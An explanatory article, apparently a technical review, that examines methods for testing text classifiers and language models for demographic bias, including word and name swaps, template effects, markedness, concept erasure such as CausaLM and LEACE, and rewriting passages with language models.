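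Lohia also swapped words that had influenced the classifier's decision, even if they had nothing to do with identity. "He is a polite white man" could become "She is a rude black woman", and the method gave the new sentence the original's label. These swaps raised the share of comments with a changed label from 4.38% to as much as 4.52%. Lohia treats this as an improvement, but finding more changes doesn't make a test better if the sentences no longer mean the same thing.

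Testers can catch nonsensical substitutions by reading a random sample of pairs for each term before running the classifier. If many of a term's substitutions make no sense, they should drop the term or restrict it to certain phrases.

### Several references to one group

Longer texts often refer to a group more than once. "Christians go to church" should become "Jews go to temple", but replacing a single word gives "Jews go to church". Replacing one word in Lohia's example of a statue of Christ in a church gives either a statue of Vishnu in a church or a statue of Christ in a temple. If the score changes, the tester can't tell whether the religion or the odd combination caused it.

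Lohia's remedy is to change the terms both separately and in combination. This raised the share of texts with a changed label in all three tests, which used a Naive Bayes classifier, a small neural network and a logistic regression, each on a different dataset. On online comments, the share rose from 3.11% to 4.38%, and for nationality terms alone from 2.37% to 5.62%. However, Lohia counts a text if any of its versions gets a different label, and the new set of versions includes all the old ones, so the share could only stay the same or rise, even for a classifier that changed labels at random.

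A fairer comparison would use one changed version of each text per condition, changing a single word in the first condition and every linked word in the second. For a text about one person, the version that matters is the one in which all the linked words agree. Mixed versions are useful only if such a text could occur, such as one about a woman with a traditionally male name.

### Names that signal more than race or gender

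Swapping names in CVs comes from audits of employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious CVs to employers advertising jobs in Boston and Chicago, randomly assigning names to them. CVs with names such as Emily Walsh received 50% more callbacks than CVs with names such as Lakisha Washington.

Random assignment makes it clear that the names caused the difference, but employers may have reacted to more than race. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) asked people which race they inferred from various names. They were less likely to perceive Jalen and Nia as Black than DaShawn and Tanisha. Highly educated Black mothers more often choose Jalen and Nia, while less educated Black mothers more often choose DaShawn and Tanisha. A name that signals race clearly may therefore also signal class. The Equity Evaluation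 Corpus includes Tanisha but not Jalen or Nia. According to Contexts' *Black Names Aren't That Simple*, Gaddis argues that careless selection of "Black" names largely explains why audits disagree about the extent of discrimination.

Language models can make the same association. *AgentFairBench* (2026) asked several models what the names in its test suggested. One model judged 93% of the Black-coded names to be lower status and Qwen judged none of them that way, while the rate for a panel of people was 56%. No model judged a White-coded name to be lower status. A name swap therefore changes race, class and familiarity together, and the size of the class signal depends on the model being tested. The researchers note that to isolate race, a tester would have to vary it while holding perceived status fixed.

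However, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a model may associate a surname with status, for example by linking it to an elite university, without favouring that surname in later decisions.

Names can also be too weak a signal of the protected attribute. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts that asked three language models for health, salary or legal advice. They signalled the user's race through a name, dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. Asked to infer race, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit label, but only 8.6% to 35.6% of the time from names, depending on the list of names. A classifier that gives the same answer after a name swap may therefore not have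 connected the name with race, and could still respond to race when the text makes it plainer.

The choice of signal often changed the conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two signals produced racial differences in opposite directions, with non-overlapping confidence intervals. The result from a single signal contradicted the majority result in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. This happened most often with dialect and rarely with names. But rewriting a request in dialect also changes its grammar and formality, so this doesn't show that names understate bias. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several signals that real users give and reporting each result separately.

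Testers don't always check how people perceive the names they use. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), an audit of how language models respond to a startup founder's pitch, used 36 names generated by ChatGPT, three for each gender within each of six origins. The researchers acknowledge that they did not check perceptions of these names with people or prediction tools, and that they used few names per origin. With only three names in a group, one unusual name can shift the average considerably. It is better to use many names from different social classes, ask people what each name suggests to them, and report the results for each name.

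### Results that depend on the wording of a template

Templates make it easy to produce thousands of sentences, but the sentences share only a few wordings. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, rewrote the seven emotional templates of the Equity Evaluation Corpus in 40 ways while keeping their content. For example, "The situation makes PERSON feel EMOTION" became "PERSON is feeling EMOTION due to the situation". They wrote the new versions by hand and had experts review them, and they did not search for wordings that would mislead a particular model.

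They then trained a sentiment classifier based on the language model RoBERTa and tested each template for a significant difference between male and female subjects. The result differed from the original template's in 13 of the 40 rewordings. Nine rewordings removed a significant difference in favour of men, one reversed it, and three produced a significant difference where the original had shown none. Some templates were more stable than others, and two gave the same result in all six of their rewordings.

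Toxicity results also changed. For each identity term, the researchers measured how far the false positive rate (the share of harmless sentences that the classifier calls toxic) was from the overall rate. Rewording five templates in 43 ways reduced the sum of these distances by 25%, from 7.69 to 5.78. The corresponding sum for false negatives, toxic sentences that the classifier calls harmless, rose by 127%, from 1.22 to 2.77. One of the five original templates accounts for about 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences, so it almost determines the total. Averaging within each template and then across templates would prevent this.

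Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022), in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, found that such changes can also reverse the ranking of models. One of their tests used classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctor bought a bagel" neither implies nor rules out "The man bought a bagel", so the correct answer is "neutral", and a classifier that chooses it less often for some occupations and genders may be relying on a stereotype. Negating the verb in both sentences leaves the correct answer unchanged, but it reduced one model's measured bias from 41.64 to 13.40 and swapped its rank with a RoBERTa model's. The ranking of three models, including this one, also varied when the researchers used different random samples of a tenth of the occupations.

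These measurements may all be correct, because a classifier's dependence on gender may differ between two sentences with the same meaning. But a result from one template applies only to that template, not to the classifier in general. A tester who wants a general result needs many templates, preferably modelled on the texts the classifier will receive, and should report how much the result varies between them.

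Ranking current models by bias remains a problem. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten audit instruments to ten frontier models. The instruments that could distinguish between the models detected class bias when comparing candidates from elite and working-class backgrounds, but disagreed on which model was most biased. Their agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. Random rankings would score above 0.29 one time in twenty.

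### Groups that usually go unmentioned

Writers tend to mention a characteristic when they think it departs from the norm. American texts often specify "a female CEO" but call a man just "a CEO", and they state a person's race more often when the person is not White. Linguists call this asymmetry markedness, where the explicit form is marked and the default is unmarked. Inserting "White" into a template therefore produces a sentence few people would write, while "Black" in the same place may sound ordinary.

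In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) suspect that this distorts many tests. They filled three sets of templates with adjectives for six racial groups. One set contains sentences such as "It was a splendid show of Black heritage", another describes occupations, and the third describes people in a good, bad or neutral light. They trained language models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative, with five training runs per model.

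They measured two kinds of false positive. A negative false positive is a positive or neutral sentence that the model labels negative, and a positive false positive is a negative or neutral sentence that it labels positive. For each kind, a group's gap is its false positive rate minus the average across the six groups. If a group's gap is above zero for negative false positives and below zero for positive ones, the model appears to be biased against that group.

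By this measure, many of the models appeared to be biased against White people. On the first set of templates, most models wrongly assigned the negative label at a significantly raised rate for White people, and all wrongly assigned the positive label at a significantly lowered rate. The results for Black people often showed a similar pattern. The table gives the difference between the highest and lowest group gaps for four of the models, averaged over the three sets of templates.

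| Model | Span of gaps, negative labels | Span of gaps, positive labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.207 | 0.143 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 0.198 | 0.154 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.032 | 0.141 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.020 | 0.089 |

Across all the trained models and template sets, the White group was at one end of the span 58% of the time for negative labels and 100% of the time for positive ones. With six groups, each would be at an end a third of the time by chance. The pattern also appeared when the researchers prompted models to classify the first set of sentences without extra training, so the training was not the cause. Further tests gave similar results for "heterosexual" and, less consistently, for male terms, which are also usually unmarked.

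The researchers conclude that these gaps come from the templates and do not reflect real hostility to White people. They hypothesize that markedness is the cause but have not tested this directly, which would require training a language model from scratch on text that mentions race with equal consistency for every group. Another possibility is that people who write "White" may often be discussing racism, which could give the word negative associations. Naming the default group does not always count against it. Garg and colleagues' classifier gave "Some people are straight" the lowest toxicity score of the five sentences.

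The effect may be weaker in current models, since all of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier and Llama-3-8B, one of the newest, had the smallest span for negative labels. Another research group has also observed the effect. An earlier version of the work, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), notes that OpenAI's researchers had found lower sentiment scores for "White" than for other races in GPT-3. They suggested that text that doesn't specify race might better represent how the model treats White people.

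Kohankhaki and colleagues therefore propose adding an unmarked version of each sentence, which doesn't state the person's group. In an invented example, a classifier labels 5% of sentences about "a cartoonist" negative, but 12% of those about "a White cartoonist" and 12% of those about "a Black cartoonist". If real writers state a cartoonist's race mainly when the cartoonist is Black, the extra seven percentage points will fall mostly on texts about Black people. A tester who compared only the two marked versions would see equal rates and miss this effect. The unmarked version is an imperfect stand-in for texts about White people, because some unmarked texts are about other groups.

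## Removing or changing a concept inside the model

Swapping words works for gender largely because English marks it in names, pronouns and a few nouns. Other concepts affect a whole passage. *CausaLM* gives the example of a news commentary about Donald Trump. Deleting his name leaves the topics, the other politicians and the choice of adjectives in place, so a classifier could probably still identify him as the subject. An applicant's religion or social class can affect a whole CV in the same way. In 2020, when the paper was written, language models could rarely change one concept in a passage and keep everything else the same. *CausaLM* therefore leaves the text alone and changes the model's internal representation of it, which is a list of numbers.

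### Training a model to forget

The method starts with a causal graph of the concepts that shape the text. For a classifier that recognises the mood of a sentence, the graph looks like this:

```
gender, race, emotion, place → text → representation → predicted mood
```

The tester picks a treated concept, whose effect they want to measure, and one or more control concepts, which may be correlated with the treated concept and which the model must keep. Here gender is the treated concept and race the control. The tester cannot choose the controls from the data alone, because the choice depends on their view of how such texts are produced.

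The next step is to make a second version of the language model under the classifier. The researchers used BERT, a model from Google that turns each word or word-piece into 768 numbers. BERT originally learned from two tasks, guessing hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. The researchers trained a copy further on these tasks and added two more: predicting the control concept and predicting the treated concept. Training tries to make this quantity small:

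$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{words}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{sentences}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{control}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{treated}}.$$

Each term on the right is an average prediction error, and training adjusts BERT to lower the total. The first three terms are added, so the total falls when BERT encodes words, sentence order and race well. The last is subtracted, so the total also falls when the gender prediction gets worse. The number $\lambda$, which was 1 in the experiments, sets the weight of the gender term relative to the others.

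The small network that predicts gender is trained to reduce its error, as usual. Only the corrections it passes back to BERT have their sign flipped, a technique called gradient reversal, so BERT is trained to increase that error. If the predictor were also trained to increase it, the predictor could simply learn to give wrong answers, and BERT would not have to remove any information about gender. Ideally, training leaves nothing about gender in the representation that the predictor can use.

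Finally, the researchers trained one mood classifier on the original BERT and another on the forgetful copy, and ran both on the same test sentences. With $p_l$ for the first classifier's probability of mood $l$ and $\tilde{p}_l$ for the second's, the estimated effect over $n$ sentences is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{l}\bigl|\,p_l(x_i) - \tilde{p}_l(x_i)\,\bigr|.$$

If one classifier gives three categories the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the difference for that sentence is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.6. The tester does not have to write a changed text.

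### How close the estimates came

To check the estimates, the researchers needed sentences in which they could also make the change by hand. They expanded the Equity Evaluation Corpus from 11 templates to 42 and generated 33,738 sentences, with a median length of 14 words, up from six. They added emotion words that fit several moods, and filler sentences that contain no information about the person but occur more often with certain moods, so that a classifier could not succeed by memorising a short list of words. Every sentence has one counterpart with the gender changed and another with the race changed.

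The corpus comes in three versions, which differ in how strongly the treated concept correlates with the mood. For gender, the correlation is 0.001 in the balanced version, 0.074 in the gentle one and 0.245 in the aggressive one. The figures for race are nearly the same. The table compares the estimates with the true effect, which is the average change in the original classifier's output when the name and pronouns change.

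| Concept and version | True effect | *CausaLM* estimate | Comparing existing texts | Nullspace projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.020 | 0.313 |
| Gender, aggressive | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.437 |
| Race, balanced | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.080 | 0.591 |
| Race, aggressive | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.190 | 0.650 |

The forgetting method gives the estimate closest to the true effect in every row, and its error is never more than 0.04. But for race in the balanced version, an error of 0.032 makes the estimate more than three times the true effect. That row matters most to someone who wants to know whether a classifier depends on race at all.

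An estimate of this kind is likely to be too high when the true effect is small, because it adds up absolute differences, and anything that makes the two classifiers disagree increases it. Two networks trained separately will disagree somewhat even if neither uses race, and one of these also had extra training on the corpus. As a control, the researchers trained a third BERT with the extra training but without the forgetting. They define the comparison between it and the original but report no value for it. They say only that using this model in place of the original gave very similar results. That suggests the extra training did little harm, but it does not show how much two runs differ by chance, and the paper lists a single random seed. Without a value for the control comparison, readers cannot tell whether 0.046 is a small effect or none.

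After BERT was trained to forget gender, a new classifier could recover gender from its representations only slightly better than chance. Classifiers for the control concepts lost 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy, which the researchers consider small. But any loss of a control concept can change the mood prediction, and the estimated effect of gender would then include that change.

Forgetting the concept made the mood classifiers more robust. The researchers trained them on the aggressive version of the data, where gender or race is a misleading clue, and tested them on the balanced version.

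| Misleading concept | Original BERT | Extra training only | Forgetful BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.1% |
| Race | 92.2% | 91.9% | 97.0% |

Here they did report the control, and it rules out the extra training as the reason for the higher accuracy. Accuracy probably rose because the new classifier relied less on the misleading concept. They did not report how much its output still changed when the gender or race in a sentence was changed, which would have tested bias directly.

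The method can also estimate the effect of concepts that no word list captures. For product reviews, the researchers picked the topic most typical of film reviews and removed it from the model. When the training data strongly linked this topic to positive reviews, the estimated effect on a sentiment classifier was 0.605 for film reviews and 0.492 for DVDs, but only about 0.27 for electronics and kitchen appliances. The effects are ordered as one would expect, but their sizes can't be checked because the true effects are unknown.

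Sometimes one concept causes another. In the researchers' example, a patient's depression leads a doctor to recommend a treatment, and the recommendation influences the clinical note. Removing the concept of depression from the model necessarily removes some information about the recommendation too, so the method estimates the total effect of depression and cannot isolate the direct effect.

### Erasing a direction

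Training a new BERT for each concept is slow. A simpler family of methods treats the representation as a point in space. If gender corresponds to a direction in that space, a tester can delete that direction and leave the others unchanged. Concept erasure is the general term for altering a representation so that a predictor can no longer detect a given concept in it.

Iterative nullspace projection, introduced in 2020, does this in rounds:

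1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the representations. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights define a direction. Scale them to a vector $w$ of length 1.
2. Remove the part of each representation that lies along that direction: $x' = x - (w \cdot x)\,w$.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the results and repeat, until none predicts gender better than chance.

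Each round also deletes any other information that lay along that direction. *CausaLM* says the method tends to overestimate effects because it doesn't protect the control concepts, and the last column of the first table seems to confirm this. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the paper applied the projection to a single summary vector for each sentence and used logistic regression to predict the mood, while its own classifiers also received the representations of all the words. Some of the 0.591 for race may come from the difference between the two kinds of classifier.

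*LEACE* (2023) replaces the rounds with a single formula. He, Li and colleagues explain in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) that the resulting representation is guaranteed to linearly guard the concept, meaning that no linear predictor can use it to do better than always giving the same answer. This holds exactly when the average representation is the same in every group. LEACE makes these averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance.

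For a concept with two values, let $\delta$ be the difference between the two groups' average representations, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the representation vary together. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, the formula reduces to

$$x' = x - \delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

The fraction is a single number that measures how far a text leans towards one group, and LEACE moves the text back by that multiple of $\delta$. Replacing $x - \mu$ with $\delta$ makes the fraction equal to 1, so the difference between the group averages disappears. Fitting the formula requires texts with known gender, but applying it to a new text doesn't. If the gender of every text is known, an even smaller edit is enough. It shifts all the texts in each group by the same amount, so that the group's average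 equals the overall average. *LEACE* calls this the oracle version.

The guarantee covers only linear predictors and only the texts used for fitting. A tester who trains a linear gender predictor on those same texts will find no gender information, even if such a predictor could still detect gender in new texts. If the women's representations vary more widely than the men's around the same average, a neural network could guess gender from the distance to that average. The later layers of a deep classifier may be able to do the same if the tester erases gender in the middle of it. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, call non-linear erasure largely an open problem, and they point to earlier evidence that adversarial training of the kind used in *CausaLM* doesn't fully remove a concept either.

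Even for linear predictors, erasing gender can damage neighbouring concepts, and He and colleagues prove that this is partly unavoidable. The argument is short. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of the men's CVs in a dataset and 40% of the women's carry the label "qualified". Let $m_1$ be the average representation of the qualified CVs after erasure and $m_0$ that of the unqualified ones. If a linear predictor cannot read gender within either label, these averages are the same for both genders, so the overall averages are

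$$\text{men: } 0.6\,m_1 + 0.4\,m_0, \qquad \text{women: } 0.4\,m_1 + 0.6\,m_0.$$

Erasing gender from the whole dataset requires these two to be equal, which is possible only if $m_1 = m_0$. In that case, a linear classifier cannot separate qualified applicants from unqualified ones. So the tester must either give up the qualification signal or accept that gender remains readable among CVs with the same label. A variant called SPLINCE, which *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) compares with LEACE, also requires the representation to keep its covariance with the task. By the same argument, SPLINCE has to leave gender readable among CVs with the same label.

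He and colleagues confirmed this on images. After LEACE, attributes were still detectable within the task labels in all four vision models they tested on pairs of facial attributes. The proof applies to any list of numbers, including representations of text. So if a score changes after erasure in a fairness test, the cause may be lost information about qualifications rather than gender.

### Erasing gender and switching it

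Erasing gender does not show what would happen if the applicant were a man, which is the usual question in a fairness test. According to *MidSteer* (2026), erasing a concept sets its covariance with the representation to zero, while switching the concept reverses the sign of that covariance. An invented example shows how much this difference can matter. Suppose a representation has two numbers, and the second is unrelated to gender. For any given value of the second number, the first averages half that value in women's texts and half that value plus 2 in men's texts. There are equally many women's and men's texts. A classifier gives the score $0.2 + 0.1 \times \text{first} + 0.05 \times \text{second}$.

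| Version of one woman's text | First number | Second number | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Gender erased with LEACE | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Gender set to "woman" | 1 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Gender set to "man" | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |

Going from a typical woman's text to a typical man's raises the score by 0.20. Erasure puts the text halfway between the two, so the score changes by only 0.10 from either side. This makes the close match in the *CausaLM* table harder to interpret, because the true effects there come from switching gender or race, while the estimates come from erasing it. The method does not guarantee that the two are equal. With three or more racial groups, erasure also cannot show which group the classifier disadvantages.

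The last two rows of the example use the method of Lemberger and Saillenfest, who call the results counterfactual representations. They split the representation $x$ into a part $x^{\perp}$ with no linear trace of the concept and a part $x^{\parallel}$ that holds the trace. For gender, the second part is a single direction among BERT's 768. They keep $x^{\perp}$ and replace the rest with the value one would predict for the other group:

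$$x^{\parallel}_{\text{new}} = W(z)\,x^{\perp} + b(z).$$

Here $z$ is the new value of the concept, and $W(z)$ and $b(z)$ come from an ordinary linear regression on texts with this value. The classifier stays the same, which avoids comparing two separately trained networks.

The researchers show that this equals the average of Pearl's structural counterfactual in a causal model that makes two assumptions: the representations are normally distributed within each group, and the random part of $x^{\parallel}$ is drawn separately for each gender. Under the second assumption, once $x^{\perp}$ is known, a woman's $x^{\parallel}$ doesn't help predict the value she would have had as a man. This sets the unobservable correlation that Silva pointed out to zero, so no data could confirm the assumption.

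In the example, setting the gender to "woman" changes a woman's score from 0.45 to 0.40, because it discards what was particular to her first number. Lemberger and Saillenfest compare the changed representation with the original, so their estimates include some of this loss. Comparing the version set to "woman" with the version set to "man" would keep the loss out of the estimates.

### Comparing altered representations with real edits

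Lemberger and Saillenfest tested the method on 40,000 new sentences in the style of the enriched corpus, this time with three racial groups. The aggressive version assigns 80% of joyful sentences and 20% of the others to one group. Their measure is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, so it ranges from 0 to 1 and its values can't be compared directly with those in the earlier table.

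| Concept and version | Effect of real edits | Estimated effect | Same predicted mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, balanced | 0.159 | 0.013 | 82.7% |
| Gender, aggressive | 0.225 | 0.280 | 71.8% |
| Race, balanced | 0.161 | 0.020 | 82.9% |
| Race, aggressive | 0.192 | 0.211 | 73.9% |

The last column is the share of sentences for which the altered representation and the edited text led to the same prediction. The estimated effects are fairly accurate for the aggressive versions but eight to twelve times too small for the balanced ones, if the real edits are the right standard.

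Lemberger and Saillenfest treat the balanced classifiers as unbiased, so they expected estimates near zero. On this view, most of the 0.159 comes from other things that change with the name. Replacing "Heidi" with "Hugh" changes the particular name as well as the gender, and taking absolute values counts every resulting fluctuation as an effect. Alternatively, the classifiers may respond to gender in individual sentences in a way that the linear method misses. Replacing "Heidi" with another White woman's name would help to decide between these explanations. If that also moved the output by about 0.16, the effect measured with real edits would mostly be noise.

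The researchers give another reason to trust the estimates in the aggressive versions. They ranked the sentences by how well the altered representation reproduced the real edit, and for gender, the estimated and true individual effects were strongly correlated (above 0.75) within the best 66%. This correlation is largely built in, because if the altered representation and the real edit lead to nearly the same output, the estimated and true effects must also be nearly the same. A tester without real edits also could not identify these sentences.

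Results on real reviews were better. For the CEBaB dataset, people rewrote restaurant reviews to change one aspect of the meal. Changing the food from bad to good raised a classifier's rating by 1.83 stars, compared with an estimate of 2.15 from the altered representations. The actual and estimated effects were 1.36 and 2.02 for service, 1.24 and 1.73 for ambiance, and 0.73 and 0.53 for noise. The method ranked the four effects correctly by size but overestimated three of them.

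The researchers also tested the method on a classifier that predicts people's occupations, using nearly 400,000 online biographies. Of the male interior designers whom the classifier identified correctly after their representation was switched to female, it had originally labelled 38% as architects. Of the female surgeons whom it identified correctly after a switch to male, it had originally labelled 11% simply as physicians. The method recovered eight of the ten pairs of occupations that an earlier study had identified by swapping gendered words in the biographies. For gender, the method therefore largely reproduces the results of word swapping, which gives some reassurance about using it for concepts where no word swap exists.

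### Turning a changed representation back into text

A tester cannot tell from the 768 numbers in an altered representation whether only the gender has changed. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025) convert the representation back into words in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*. They encode a biography of up to 64 tokens as one vector and change the gender in that vector. A language model trained for this task then generates a text that could have produced the altered vector. A second model encodes the text, compares the result with the altered vector and corrects the text, repeating this up to 20 times.

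One study both erased gender with LEACE and switched it with MiMiC, which gives one group's representations the same mean and covariance as the other's. After a switch from female to male, the share of texts whose subject people judged to be a man rose from 3% to 82%. After a switch from male to female, the share judged to be about a woman rose from 10% to 86%.

Readers took 85% of the original women's biographies to be about women. After LEACE erased gender from the vectors, they took 26% to be about women and 66% to be about men, and found only 8% unclear. Removing gender from a vector therefore does not necessarily remove it from the text generated from that vector, plausibly because the language model has to use some pronoun and tends to use "he".

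The texts also show what else changes with gender. In biographies of doctors switched from male to female, "Dr." often became "Ms". More generally, words such as "maternal" and "domestic" became more frequent, while words such as "hardware" and "enterprise" became less frequent. One Florida lawyer's original biography mentioned only "a variety of different issues", but the female version listed employment, real estate, bankruptcy and family law. A stronger version of MiMiC made the lawyer a specialist in family law, including child custody.

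These additions show that all the linear methods change whatever is correlated with gender in the data, whether or not gender caused it. If female lawyers in the dataset practise family law more often, switching a lawyer's representation from male to female also moves it toward family law. This changes too much for a tester who wants to measure only the direct effect of gender. Estimates of the total effect may also be wrong, because the correlation may come from how the biographies were collected.

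Converting a representation back into text can itself change other details. In one example, a woman with a first degree from Emory University and a law degree from Houston became a man with the two universities swapped. That swap could easily affect the score in a test of CV screening. Avitan and colleagues therefore also convert unaltered representations back into text, which shows how much the conversion alone changes. A tester should compare the scores of the gender-switched texts with the scores of these versions, not with those of the original texts.

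Adding the generated texts to a classifier's training data reduced the gap between how often it recognised men's and women's occupations from 14.3 to 10.6 percentage points, averaged over occupations. Deleting the gendered words from the training biographies, a much simpler method, reduced the gap almost as much, to 11.2 points.

All of these methods require access to a model's internals. The forgetting method retrains BERT's twelve layers, and the linear methods read a representation and replace it with an edited one. Companies that offer their models only as an online service generally allow neither. Converting representations back to text partly gets around this, because a tester can change the gender in an open model's representation and send the resulting text to a closed model. But the text will reflect what the open model associates with gender, including family law.

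## Rewriting whole passages

A tester can also ask a person or a language model to rewrite a whole passage so that one concept changes and the rest stays the same. This works for concepts that no word list covers, and it doesn't require access to a model's internals.

People can rewrite whole passages well, but slowly. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) reports that editors usually receive rules and examples, change as little as they can, keep the text grammatical and check one another's work. In one project, editing and checking a single text took four to five minutes and cost about $0.80. At that rate, 10,000 texts would take about 750 hours and cost $8,000.

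The survey mostly covers edits meant to change a text's label, such as turning a negative film review into a positive one. Researchers also call these edited texts counterfactuals, but a fairness test requires changing the protected attribute, and the correct label should usually stay the same.

### "Make this not about Muslims"

Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, used LaMDA, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters, to rewrite comments. They started from harmless internet comments that mentioned Islam, Judaism, transgender people or people who are not straight. For each comment, they wanted a version that no longer referred to the group but kept the meaning and the correct label. Their method therefore tests whether mentioning a group raises a toxicity score, without having to compare two groups.

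1. They chose comments of 10 to 45 words. At least 80% of annotators had said that the comment referred to the group, and at most 10% had called it toxic.
2. They showed LaMDA seven examples of unrelated rewriting, such as making a sentence scarier, followed by the comment and an instruction such as "make this not about Muslims".
3. They collected up to 16 attempts and discarded any that merely repeated the comment or the prompt.
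4. A program kept attempts that scored above 0.5 on both BLEU, which measures shared wording, and BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. A small classifier also had to find the group absent.
5. The attempt with the highest average of the two similarity scores went to human raters. If no attempt survived, LaMDA tried again, up to five times.

Three of the researchers acted as raters and judged whether each rewrite was fluent, whether it still referred to the group openly or by implication, and whether it should keep the same label. They also rated similarity of meaning from 0 to 4. A 4 meant no unnecessary changes, a 3 allowed a similar or neutral substitute such as "Christian" for "Muslim", and a 2 allowed small additions or a change of topic. A usable rewrite had to pass the first three checks and score at least 2.

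Using unrelated examples in step 2 mattered. The researchers also tried examples about transgender people, the last two of which mentioned beauty pageants and a weightlifter from New Zealand. LaMDA's responses to 100 comments then included 31 references to weightlifters and 22 to New Zealand.

The raters compared four methods on 200 comments about Islam. LaMDA and Polyjuice sometimes produced nothing, so LaMDA's percentages are out of 191 rewrites and Polyjuice's are out of 162.

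| Method | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting listed words | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
| Replacing them with Christian terms | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice, an earlier rewriting model | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| LaMDA | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |

The word list did best here, but Islam suits it unusually well because mosques, the Quran and Allah all have Christian counterparts. For the other three groups, 36% to 51% of LaMDA's rewrites were usable, compared with 35% to 50% for word lists. The researchers tried the word lists on only 20 comments per group. Word lists can do far worse on other text. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), people judged samples of 100 sentences and found that plain swaps were correct 40% of the time for gender and 6% for religion.

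LaMDA could also make changes that no reasonable list would include. One commenter argued that headscarves are a cultural choice because some Muslim women don't wear them. LaMDA rewrote the comment to be about yarmulkes and Jewish men, changing the garment, the religion and the gender together. In another comment, it replaced JPFO, the initials of a Jewish gun-rights group, with NRA. Lists also fail where the majority group usually goes unnamed. For example, changing "transgender athletes" to "cisgender athletes" still brings transgender athletes to mind.

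Fryer and colleagues then ran the usable rewrites of the comments about Islam through Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier. The average score fell by 0.08 when Christian terms replaced Muslim ones, by 0.15 with LaMDA's rewrites, and by 0.17 when the Muslim terms were simply deleted. The researchers suspect that the classifier treats any mention of religion as somewhat toxic, which cannot be detected by swapping one religion for another.

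That is plausible, but each method succeeded on different comments, so the averages cover different sets. Some of LaMDA's rewrites also changed the subject. "Some people are born transgender" became "Some people are born left-handed", which replaces a disputed claim with an undisputed one. Such changes may explain part of the larger fall. A fairer comparison would use only comments for which every method produced a close rewrite.

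The researchers needed so many attempts because LaMDA often failed to follow the instruction. Their ranking of the attempts was also poor. Of the 200 comments whose top-ranked rewrite failed, 105 had a plausible one further down the list. Newer prompts specify the edit much more precisely. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a prompt that specifies whether to keep or change each concept, and restricts the edit to the clause that states it. For example, changing the gender in "Person 1 is a gay man" should give "a gay woman", and changing the sexual orientation should give "a straight man".

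People also find recent models' counterfactuals convincing. Toker and colleagues asked raters how likely it was that the same person had written both texts in a pair, in parallel worlds that differed in one concept. The ratings averaged 4.44 out of 5. But GPT-4o had written both texts from the same recorded inputs, which is easier than rewriting a stranger's comment.

### What the instruction should hold fixed

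Whoever writes the rewriting instruction must decide whether the test measures the direct or the total effect of the protected attribute. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, derive the instruction from a causal graph. The language model rewrites the text to change one concept and keeps the confounders unchanged. It must also keep the mediators unchanged if the test measures the direct effect, but it may change them if the test measures the total effect.

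For example, a job applicant might write, "I'm a Muslim from Bradford. I have a degree in finance, and since graduating I have worked at an Islamic bank." Where people grow up influences both their religion and the jobs available nearby, so Bradford is a confounder and stays in both versions. The employer is a mediator if the applicant's religion led to that job.

| Held fixed | Rewritten passage | Question it answers |
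|---|---|---|
| Confounders and mediators | "I'm a Christian from Bradford. I have a degree in finance, and since graduating I have worked at an Islamic bank." | Does the stated religion change the score of an applicant with this career? |
| Confounders only | "I'm a Christian from Bradford. I have a degree in finance, and since graduating I have worked at a building society." | Would this applicant have scored differently if they had been Christian, with whatever career followed? |

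A classifier that ignores an applicant's stated religion but undervalues experience at Islamic banks passes a test that changes only the stated religion, but fails one that also changes the employer. Both tests have a weakness. Few Christians work at Islamic banks, so the score from the first test may reflect an unusual combination of religion and employer. The second test requires guessing where the applicant would have worked if they were Christian, and a different employer might produce a different score.

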